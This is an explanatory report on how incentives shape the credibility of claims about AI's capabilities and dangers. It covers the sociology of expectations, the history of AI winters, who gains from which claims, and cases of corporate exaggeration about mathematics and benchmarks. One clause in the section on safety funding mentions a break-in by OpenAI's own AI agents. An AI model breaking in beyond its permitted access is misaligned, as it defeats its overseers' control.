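# How hype incentives affect the credibility of claims about AI's capabilities and dangers

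## What is hype, and why do new technologies attract it?

Hype is promotion that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. Artificial intelligence (AI) has attracted a great deal of it since researchers named the field in the 1950s. Some of it concerns what AI systems can do, and some the harm they may cause. Both kinds can bring the speaker money, attention or influence if people believe them, so outsiders have trouble knowing how much to trust them.

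In this report, a capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do, such as "this program reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist". A risk claim is a statement about harm that AI causes or may cause, such as "this program could help an amateur make a dangerous virus". An interested speaker is someone who gains if the audience believes a claim, whether or not it is true, such as the company that sells the X-ray program or a campaigner whose donations rise with public alarm. A credibility discount is how much less weight a listener gives a claim because of who makes it. Deciding how large the discount should be is hard, because the seller of the X-ray program probably also knows more about it than anyone else.

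### Hype, lies and honest mistakes

Scholars define hype differently. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any performance claim or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition is broad enough to include a researcher's tentative guess. The philosopher Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), defines it more narrowly, as "misrepresentation and overinflation" of what AI can do. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of the excitement around ChatGPT, Bareis (2026) adds that exaggeration becomes hype only when journalists, users and investors pass it on.

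A made-up case shows how hype differs from lying and from honest mistakes. The founder of the X-ray company tells investors that her program beats radiologists. If her own tests show that it does worse, she is lying. If a large, careful test shows that it does better, and someone later discovers that the test images had the wrong labels, she has made an honest mistake. If she has one small, encouraging trial and announces that hospitals will need no radiologists in five years, that is hype, whether or not she believes it.

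Bareis would describe her state of mind more harshly. In this view, people who drive hype mostly stop caring whether what they say is true, rather than lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this indifference "bullshit". The evidence is company websites, *New York Times* articles and public statements by seventeen prominent figures, from company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI to academic scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Such texts can show that a claim was stronger than its support, but they are poor evidence of what the speaker cared about, and one attitude seems unlikely to fit all seventeen.

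For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype could damage their research, because the public came to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to win over investors and secure funding. Those who did knew roughly what was true, while other people presumably believe everything they promise. A definition of hype based on the gap between claim and evidence covers both groups, because it doesn't depend on what the speaker believes.

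### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future attract money, people and rules, and so help to shape that future. It grew out of science and technology studies, the social science of how researchers and engineers work. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the approach as looking *at* the future instead of *into* it. For example, if someone predicts that air taxis will fly by 2035, a forecaster asks whether they will, while a sociologist of expectations studies what people are doing this year because of the prediction, such as firms raising money or ministries drafting rules.

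In *Promising technology*, an early and influential Dutch doctoral thesis, Van Lente (1993) followed expectations at three scales: a single research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. His central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. At AKZO, expectations set the research agenda and protected the project.

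*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle in which promises about a technology attract funding and are then revised. Someone offers a rather vague picture of a possible world, such as one in which cheap filters clean all industrial waste water. Others repeat it, and the picture becomes a shared agenda. To act on it, they have to specify which functions the filter must perform, and that list gives a funder something to pay for. The money creates a protected space, a project whose members can work for some years without having to sell anything. In return, the engineers are obliged to produce a filter that meets the list. What they learn leads to a revised promise and a new list, and the cycle starts again. Over many rounds the gap between the promise and the working device may shrink, though according to Borup and Konrad it does not always.

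Expectations about a technology can affect who is chosen to regulate it. In the early 1990s, supporters of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, expected whole pig organs to be available soon. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that the official committee had therefore taken on a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons. Researchers were also interested in putting animal cells into the human nervous system, but the committee's membership reflected the most discussed prospect, whole-organ transplants.

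Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) drew together research on technological expectations in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises their argument that promising a technology brings in the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Sociologists call such statements performative. Brown and Michael stress that the effect has limits, since many promised futures never arrived. The effect is also hard to prove. A case study can trace how people used a promise to win a grant, but it cannot easily show that they would have failed without the promise, because good technologies attract both money and praise.

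New technologies attract hype mostly because people have nothing but claims to judge them by. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers who began studying these dynamics together in 2002, observes that novel fields often rely heavily on visionary claims. A shopper can try out a vacuum cleaner, and Borup and Konrad point out that such products usually come close to what was promised. An investor in an unbuilt technology has only claims about it, and must compare them with claims about its rivals. Brown and Michael argue that the sharper this competition becomes, the further ahead competitors push their claims.

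### The certainty trough

People's confidence in a technology varies with their distance from the work behind it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, described a pattern he called the certainty trough. Uncertainty is high among the people who run the experiments, because they have seen how much can go wrong. It falls among committed users of the results, who are one step removed and see the findings but not the difficulties of producing them. It rises again among competitors and outsiders, who may object on moral, economic or political grounds.

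Brown and Michael tested the idea against their interviews on xenotransplantation. By then nearly everyone they spoke to regarded the hopes of the early 1990s as naive, but opinion split on stem cells, which had become the new hope of transplant medicine. A kidney surgeon who had lived through the earlier disappointment saw no reason to expect obstacles on the same scale, because putting a pig kidney into a human, unlike growing human cells, goes "against basic biology". A leading researcher at the Roslin laboratory in Edinburgh, which set off much of the interest in cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles. "The pressure is to hype," this researcher said, because people were looking for money.

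The surgeon had learned caution as an expert in one field but did not apply it as a potential user of the next. Closeness therefore means closeness to the particular work, and a scientist's general standing is a weak substitute. Still, Brown and Michael call their material a "small fieldwork snapshot", and a few interviews can illustrate a trough without showing how common it is.

Brown and Michael also found that scientists who are raising money sound very certain, although they are as close to the work as anyone can be. This does not fit the model, so they argue that such a scientist has two roles. As a researcher, the scientist has doubts, but as an entrepreneur, the same person uses the research results to attract investment and so speaks as a user. This explanation preserves the model but weakens it, because distance from the laboratory no longer predicts how certain a person will sound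 unless the listener also knows which role that person is playing.

### Why disappointment tends to follow

Xenotransplantation followed a typical pattern, in which the technology seemed most promising before researchers had got far enough to encounter the later obstacles. Gene transfer seemed to offer a way past hyperacute rejection, the immune attack that destroys an animal organ soon after surgery, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Researchers assumed that once they had overcome this first attack, pig organs would behave much like human ones, but they then ran into further immune barriers.

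Hype comes from incentives as well as ignorance. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain at once when share value rises, whereas a later failure mainly harms investors, patients and policymakers. When interest in one field fades, the entrepreneurs can move to another, so they have little reason to limit their initial promises. *Beyond the hype* (2023), a study of AI and robots in healthcare, describes how overly optimistic expectations attract newcomers and money, and how work can come to a standstill for the remaining innovators once the excitement subsides.

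This pattern calls for some caution because much of the evidence consists of people's memories, and Brown and Michael themselves warn that people revise what they once expected to fit how things turned out. Technologies can also advance after a period of disappointment. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

The consultancy Gartner made this rise and fall famous with its "hype cycle" chart, introduced in 1995. The curve climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough), then rises gently to a plateau where the technology is in productive use. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) notes that consultancies offer such models to help clients time their strategic investments, whereas academic researchers are more interested in what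 expectations lead people to do.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects several objections to the chart. Critics have called it a folk theory, meaning a rule of thumb that practitioners share without having established it, and have found it inaccurate and too simple to capture the chance events that drive innovation. A decision-maker who trusts the curve may therefore wait for a recovery that never comes. Brown and Michael do not discuss Gartner, but they identify a deeper fault in any model of this shape. High expectations are the evidence that a technology is at an early stage, and the early stage is also the explanation for the high expectations. This reasoning is circular, so an investor can learn nothing from a technology's position on the curve except how excited people are.

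Technologies also don't all follow the same path. Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on van Lente and colleagues, argues that a narrow promise is easy to falsify and hard to recover from, while supporters of a broad one can change the application, the name or the date. The example is artificial general intelligence, a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can, whose promoters place many of its benefits in a distant and undefined future. A distant date makes a promise hard to check, but not necessarily false. A new name also allows a new round of promotion. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, recalls making the same criticisms of "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins", labels for similar ideas about using sensors and digital maps in towns.

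### The perceptron, the Lighthill report and the "AI winter"

AI has an often-told story of this kind. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research showed reporters the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input x₁, x₂, … by a weight and outputs "yes" if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds a threshold θ. It adjusts the weights after a wrong output. In the demonstration, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts.

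The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The gap between what the machine did with the marked cards and that list is plainly hype. The newspaper also reported that the Navy would spend about a year and $100,000 building a perceptron that could read and write, a promise that was on its way to becoming a requirement. The Navy sponsored the research but did not do it, and the certainty trough would predict the greatest confidence in that position. But Rosenblatt, who designed the machine, also told reporters that it would be the first to think as the human brain does, so he was speaking in the entrepreneur's role too.

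A simple perceptron cannot learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold θ, and θ could not be below zero, because the machine must output "no" when both inputs are off. The two weights together would then also exceed θ, so the machine would wrongly output "yes" when both inputs were on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published much more general results about such limits in a 1969 book, and American interest in the approach, already fading, fell further.

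Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had made discoveries with the major impact that researchers had promised. He was most critical of robotics. He thought one recurring obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible sequences of choices multiplies with each step. A program that must choose among ten options at each of six steps faces a million sequences. Afterwards, British support for AI shrank to a few universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut back in the mid-1970s.

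*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* gives the usual explanation, in which a build-up of hype brought on the "AI winters", periods when funders and the public lost faith in AI. Specialists generally count two, in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Galanos disputes this explanation on two grounds. First, AI is a collection of applications, and many kept developing through the supposed winters. The later revival depended on that work. Second, the word "winter" implies that these periods must recur on schedule. Galanos's history gives weight to academic rivalry, political manoeuvring and international competition, and to funders who wanted industrial or military tools and had little interest in artificial brains. In Galanos's account, hype tends to move from one social group to another instead of fading away.

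The chronology supports the doubters. The perceptron had lost favour in America before Lighthill wrote his report, and he mainly criticised British work that used different methods. In 1969 the US Congress had also told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, which would have reduced AI funding even if researchers had kept every promise. But Galanos accepts that visionary researchers exaggerated what they could do in the short term, and Lighthill judged the field against those exaggerations. The simple story is right about that, but it lacks evidence that broken promises alone caused the funding cuts.

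It also leaves out whether the forecasts came true. The Navy's 1958 forecasts included later machines that would recognise people and translate speech. Software now does both, using networks of adjustable weights that descend in part from Rosenblatt's. The forecasts were still hype, because the evidence for them in 1958 was a computer that could tell left from right.

### Feared futures

This mechanism can also work with unpleasant futures. Van Lente wrote of futures that "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions", and *Promises Past and Future*, a study of gene therapy, also cites other scholars' work on "futures to be avoided". Borup and Konrad found that hopeful expectations outnumber fearful ones in most technical fields, though in energy, threats and risks had long shaped public policy alongside promises. AI may be another exception. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences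 in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have "performed so well" in the media.

The steps are the same as for the water filter. Someone describes a disaster in general terms, others repeat the description, and a government asks what protection would have to achieve. The answer becomes a specification, then a budget, then an institute whose staff must deliver the protection. Their jobs now depend in part on the fear, so they have a stake in what they say about it, as the engineers did. Their salaries are not evidence for or against the disaster being likely.

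## Who gains from which claims about AI?

Staff at a safety institute are only one of the groups with a stake in claims about AI, and different groups gain from different claims. A start-up seeking investment gains if investors think its product is powerful and safe, while a writer selling a sceptical book gains if readers think AI hardly works. The table below lists these incentives, but they aren't enough to predict what any one person will say, and people in every row sometimes say things that cost them money.

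| Speaker | What pays | Capability claims favoured | Danger claims favoured | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies raising money | Investment, customers, a higher share price | Strong | Usually low, sometimes high | Customers who test the product, lawsuits, a wish to hide plans from rivals |
| Employees with shares | A higher share price | Strong | Low or manageable | Conscience, reputation among colleagues |
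| Academics seeking grants | Grants, publications, press coverage | Strong for their own methods | High if the grant is for work on safety, otherwise low | Expert reviewers, researchers who repeat the work |
| Safety organisations | Donations, influence on policy | Strong | High | Technical critics, the need for access to companies' models |
| Critics with books and audiences | Sales, subscriptions, speaking fees, grants | Weak from sceptics, strong from those who predict catastrophe | High, though they fear different harms | Events that contradict a published position |
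| Journalists | Readers, speed, exclusive stories | Surprising ones, strong or weak | High | Corrections, well-informed readers |
| Politicians | Votes, donations, credit for new jobs | Strong | Low when courting investors, high when proposing rules | Opponents, voters who remember broken promises |

### Companies and their employees

A listed company can raise its share price by persuading investors that it uses AI well. In *AI Hype or Reality?*, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) studied companies' quarterly conference calls with investors. The number of sentences mentioning AI rose more than fivefold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of those sentences were positive.

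Some of that rise must reflect a real change in the technology. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared talk with action at 721 American companies outside the information technology sector. Li measured talk by how often managers described current, in-house AI work on the calls, and action by the share of the company's jobs whose descriptions mentioned AI. Companies that talked more than others also employed more AI staff. But when a company started to talk more, it did not hire more over the next two years, although talk had predicted hiring before 2019.

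Li then looked at how much money each chief executive gains when the share price rises by 1%. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose executives were in the top fifth increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies in the bottom fifth. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) The equivalent difference in AI staffing was below 0.1. The gap between talk and staffing had followed similar paths in both groups before the release, so the executives' rewards are a plausible cause. Another possible cause is that executives with large shareholdings run companies that had more use for chatbots, which a company can start using without hiring anyone.

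These rewards do not last. Li found that share prices rose around calls in which managers talked about AI, but over the next nine months to a year investors marked down companies that had not backed the talk with hiring. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, report a similar pattern among listed Chinese companies, whose shares did unusually well for three to six months after inflated AI claims and unusually badly over the six to twelve months after them. A manager who sells before the fall keeps the gain. The gap between talk and investment was also wider at companies that had trouble raising money, which is consistent with the idea that companies exaggerate because they need funds.

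Some audiences react badly to the AI label. *How to Disclose?* (2026) finds that crowdfunding campaigns that disclosed their use of AI were less likely to reach their target and raised less money. It suggests this may be because backers suspect exaggeration or think a creator who relies on AI is less competent. Companies also have mixed incentives when talking about danger, because customers and regulators want to hear that a product is safe, but a warning may advertise how powerful it is.

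Employees who own shares have much the same interests as their company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees will become millionaires when they sell, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Until then, their wealth rises and falls with what investors believe about AI.

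Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The pledge weakens the motive of personal luxury, but the founders still have an interest in a high share price, because someone who plans to give a fortune to global health would also want it to be larger.

Staff do not always take their employer's side, however. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations lined up with those of a direct competitor. So owning shares does not determine a person's politics, although employees lose little money from a donation compared with a fall in the share price.

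### How many "AI start-ups" used AI?

The best-known figure on exaggeration by young companies comes from a venture capital firm, MMC Ventures. For *The State of AI 2019* (2019), it individually reviewed 2,830 "purported" AI start-ups in 13 European countries and found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in 1,580 cases. That is 56%, though the firm described it as approximately 60%.

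A company could fail MMC's test and still use some AI, as long as AI was not central to its product, so the 44% that failed had not necessarily lied. Many had not called themselves AI companies. According to HEC Paris, a French business school, the label often came from other people's websites. The companies had little reason to object, because "AI start-ups" can attract 15 to 50% more funding, by HEC Paris's estimate.

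Part of that premium has an innocent explanation. MMC Ventures points out that AI companies have to raise more because their products take longer to develop and need expensive specialists, and that many investors were competing for few companies, which pushed the sums up further. The raw premium therefore doesn't measure how much investors were paying for the "AI" label itself.

Others exaggerated the finding as they repeated it. The Irish Times' headline, *Many of Europe's artificial intelligence start-ups have no AI*, turned "not material" into "no AI". By 2023, Palladium's *You Can't Trust the AI Hype*, an essay attacking hype, claimed that "up to 40 percent" of Europe's AI companies used no machine learning at all and still received the higher funding. MMC had not shown either of these things about the 40%. The essay makes a fair case that venture capitalists and founders profit from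 excitement about AI, but its author also had an incentive to use the stronger claim, because it supported the essay's argument.

MMC also stood to gain from its report. It invests in start-ups, and a report showing that real AI companies are spreading, and that recognising them takes expertise, is good advertising for such a firm. Still, it would be odd for MMC to invent a count that removes more than a thousand companies from a fashionable field.

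### Academics and the language of grants

Academics need grants, and many leading AI academics also take money from technology companies. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* describes a "novelty trap" in which funders expect quick returns, which gives researchers reason to exaggerate how fast and original their work is and to say less about its safety and reliability.

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, tested whether grant proposals that use more promotional language are more successful. They had the full text of 16,730 proposals, including rejected ones, which researchers rarely get to see. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, received 13,520 of them, and two American public funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF),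 received the rest. The proposals came from many sciences, so the results are not specific to AI. For each proposal, they calculated the share of words that were on a list of 139 promotional terms, such as "unique" and "revolutionary".

A typical proposal contained one promotional word in every hundred. At the Danish foundation, the estimated chance of funding was 11% for proposals with the fewest promotional words and 21% for those with the most. These estimates are adjusted for the applicant's record, age and gender, the field, the year and the style of the text. Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

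This study was observational, so better scientists may write more confidently in ways the adjustments missed. Proposals with more of these words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, judging by their references. But that measure of novelty had no significant relationship with funding when Peng and colleagues tested it directly. If the measure is sound, reviewers responded more to claims of originality than to originality itself, so an applicant with a truly new idea would be unwise to describe it modestly.

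Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI involvement won funding more often at the NIH, but that there was no significant relationship at the NSF. A result about wording at one funder may therefore not hold at another.

Scientists' incentives to emphasise AI's dangers depend on who funds them. A researcher seeking funding for a medical AI system gains little by dwelling on its failures, while one applying to a programme on AI risk has to argue that there is a risk.

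### Safety organisations and their donors

Many organisations that study AI risks or campaign about them depend on a small number of donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors but warns that its figures are often best guesses. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million. For 2026, the bulletin expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed 86% of its money to AI in 2025.

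The donors say openly what they want to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invites projects that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI", so someone who thinks those risks are negligible has little to propose. Safety organisations therefore have reason to favour claims that AI is highly capable as well as dangerous, since a weak system is not an urgent threat. But funding does not explain where their concern came from. Many people founded or joined these organisations because they were already alarmed, often for less pay than an AI company would have offered them.

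Funding for AI safety has also become tied to the AI companies. The research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant. According to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, by the bulletin's count, and may give $250 million in 2026.

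An organisation that depends on donations tied to AI companies' share prices would have a reason to say that AI is dangerous but that good research can make it safe. It would have less reason to say that the companies should stop developing AI, because its donations would shrink if the share prices fell. This is a prediction from the incentives, and testing it would require comparing what such organisations said before and after they received the money, as well as comparing them with similar organisations that did not receive it.

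### Critics, journalists and politicians

Critics of AI sell books, newsletters and talks, but they do not all favour the same claims. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that AI is weaker than its makers say and already does real harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI would wipe out humanity if it became more capable than people, which would require it to be far stronger than it is now.

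Foundations fund sceptical criticism of AI as well as work on catastrophe. The DAIR Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google, began with about $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The sums are much smaller than those for AI safety, but critics face similar pressure. Those who built a following on AI's failures may lose readers if they say it now works, as may people who warn of catastrophe if they say the danger has passed.

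Journalists need readers and have little time. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* points out that they may also lack the technical background to judge a claim, even when a researcher describes the work accurately. A study of health research suggests that much of the exaggeration in science news is already in the press releases journalists receive, although many people blame the journalists. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories.

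One study checked press releases for three faults: giving readers stronger advice than the paper did, claiming more about cause and effect than a correlation supported, and drawing conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. Each fault appeared in 33 to 40% of the relevant releases. When a release had one of these faults, the news stories about the research usually had it too.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after an accurate release |
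|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Among releases with inflated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The gap was also about seven percentage points for each of the other two faults, and chance could explain each gap. Because all three gaps were in the same direction, a modest benefit is still possible. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats put reporters off. Press officers may therefore be exaggerating for little or no benefit because they believe it brings more coverage.

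Politicians have the least consistent interests in the table. A minister who wants a company to build a data centre gains by describing AI as powerful and under control, while a legislator with a bill to regulate the same company gains by describing AI as powerful and out of control. The same politician may take both positions in different years. In either position, politicians have reason to accept strong claims about AI's capabilities, since weak AI would justify neither subsidising the data centre nor regulating the company.

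### Lies, wishful thinking and selection

Rewards can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies. Some speakers exaggerate on purpose. Others come to believe claims that benefit them, which psychologists call motivated belief. Still others are sincere and unbiased but reach the public only because an employer, donor or editor picked them for views they already held.

Deliberate exaggeration is the easiest kind of hype to recognise once the evidence comes out. In 2015, the Chinese company Baidu turned out to have cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* cites the case as an attempt to support inflated marketing.

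Motivated belief is harder to see, but experiments can isolate it. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and other economists gave pairs of people the same file on a real motorcycle accident and told one to act for the injured rider and the other for the driver. Each then privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Those acting for the rider guessed about $14,500 higher on average. Neither side had anything to gain by lying, so the role had changed what they believed. When people learned their role only after reading the file, the gap was much smaller.

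Ambiguous terms can make this kind of self-deception easier. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* observes that "reasoning" has both an everyday meaning and a narrow technical one in AI, roughly the production of intermediate text before an answer. A researcher can sincerely use the word in its technical sense while investors pay for reasoning in the everyday sense.

Selection can have a strong effect without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose 100 honest experts each estimate how many years it will take until AI can run a small company unaided, and the true answer is ten. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years. The average of all 100 forecasts would typically miss by 3/√100, or 0.3 years.

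Now suppose that television producers invite only the five experts with the earliest dates. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error of the most extreme 5% at one end is

φ(1.645) ÷ 0.05 × σ ≈ 2.06σ,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 5%, and φ(1.645), about 0.103, is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The guests are therefore about six years too early on average, and viewers hear that AI will run companies in four years. Every guest is honest, and none had a motive to err in that direction.

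If the producers want a debate, they may instead pick guests from the most extreme 2.5% at each end. The guests' errors then cancel on average, but each guest is off by about 2.3 standard deviations, or seven years. Viewers hear estimates of three years and seventeen, although most of the experts gave answers between seven and thirteen.

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and people who expect it to end the world are more likely to apply to a safety fund. Employers and donors also select for these beliefs. Once hired or funded, people may start to believe what their colleagues and pay encourage, so selection and motivated belief can reinforce each other.

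It is rarely possible to tell from the measured effects which mechanism caused them. Li's result is hard to explain by the selection of optimistic executives, because the same companies changed their talk after ChatGPT appeared, but the executives could have been lying or carried away. The difference matters for remedies, since the threat of a fine may deter lying but not exaggeration that executives sincerely believe. In the grant study, all three mechanisms could have contributed.

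The forecasting example also assumes that experts' forecasts are right on average. If most experts expect progress to be slower than it will be, the five with the earliest dates may be closest to the truth. A viewer who hears only those five cannot tell whether this is the case.

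## How far have claims about AI's abilities been inflated?

Some claims about individual products or results have been inflated, with several companies announcing that a model had done something it had not. But over the past two years, AI as a whole improved faster than most forecasters expected.

### Ten "solved" problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, many of which remain unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff were using the company's GPT-5 model to search for papers about the open ones.

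eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a modest finding grew. The first post credited GPT-5 with having "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned these into ten "previously unsolved" problems and added that all had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim, according to The Decoder.

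Nobody outside the company had checked the claim. Bloom checked it within days and called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom's site listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, and it looks similar to "previously unsolved". Weil may have misread it in good faith, although an executive with a new model to promote is more likely to misread in the model's favor. Finding forgotten solutions in scattered old papers is useful to mathematicians, so an accurate description would still have given OpenAI something to boast about.

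### One disproved conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Place n points on a flat surface. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with a cleverly chosen spacing does better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

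pairs, where C is a constant. Because log log n keeps growing, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the extra part would always shrink to zero as n grows.

The model's proof gives arrangements of n points, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. This disproves the conjecture, which required δ to shrink toward zero as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the new arrangements are guaranteed to have more pairs than the old grid only when log log n exceeds C/0.014, or about 71 times C, which would take an extremely large number of points. The result matters to theory but has no obvious practical use.

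This time, mathematicians checked the proof before OpenAI announced it. Sellke and another OpenAI mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, verified it first, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A group of outside mathematicians then checked it and wrote a companion paper, which OpenAI (2026) published with the announcement. Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* puts their number at nine.

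Bloom, who had rejected the October claim, contributed to the companion paper. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called the proof a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

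Several of the experts qualified their praise. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they said that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer, because it would probably have needed new methods. The model had applied existing tools from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI also chose whom to consult and which remarks to display. But it published the proof, so any mathematician could check it for mistakes, and the nine would have damaged their own reputations by approving a flawed proof.

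OpenAI had much the same reasons to impress people in October and in May, so anyone who discounted all its claims about mathematics equally would have trusted it too much in October or too little in May. Anyone who concluded from the October episode that AI could not do original mathematics turned out to be wrong within seven months.

### An edited video and a specially tuned model

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. Gemini appeared to watch a man's hands through a camera and chat with him aloud as he drew a duck and played games. Google later told Bloomberg that its staff had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene the man makes three hand gestures and Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors unprompted. Google's account of how it made the video shows that staff had given Gemini pictures of all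 three gestures together and hinted that it was a game.

The video's description said that Google had shortened the delays and the answers, but not that it had used still frames and typed prompts. The answers came from Gemini, but Google exaggerated the experience of using it. This mattered because a fast spoken conversation about live video is much harder to provide than an answer about three photographs. In April 2025 Google began offering phone users live conversations about what their cameras showed.

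Companies can also mislead with a true number. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Meta second on the site, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned to please voters, a different model from the one people could download. Meta's announcement included that label, but few readers would have understood what it implied. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

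Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result even without special tuning. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only through luck in the voting, following a normal distribution, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. However, luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall from second to 32nd, and the tuning probably inflated the score more.

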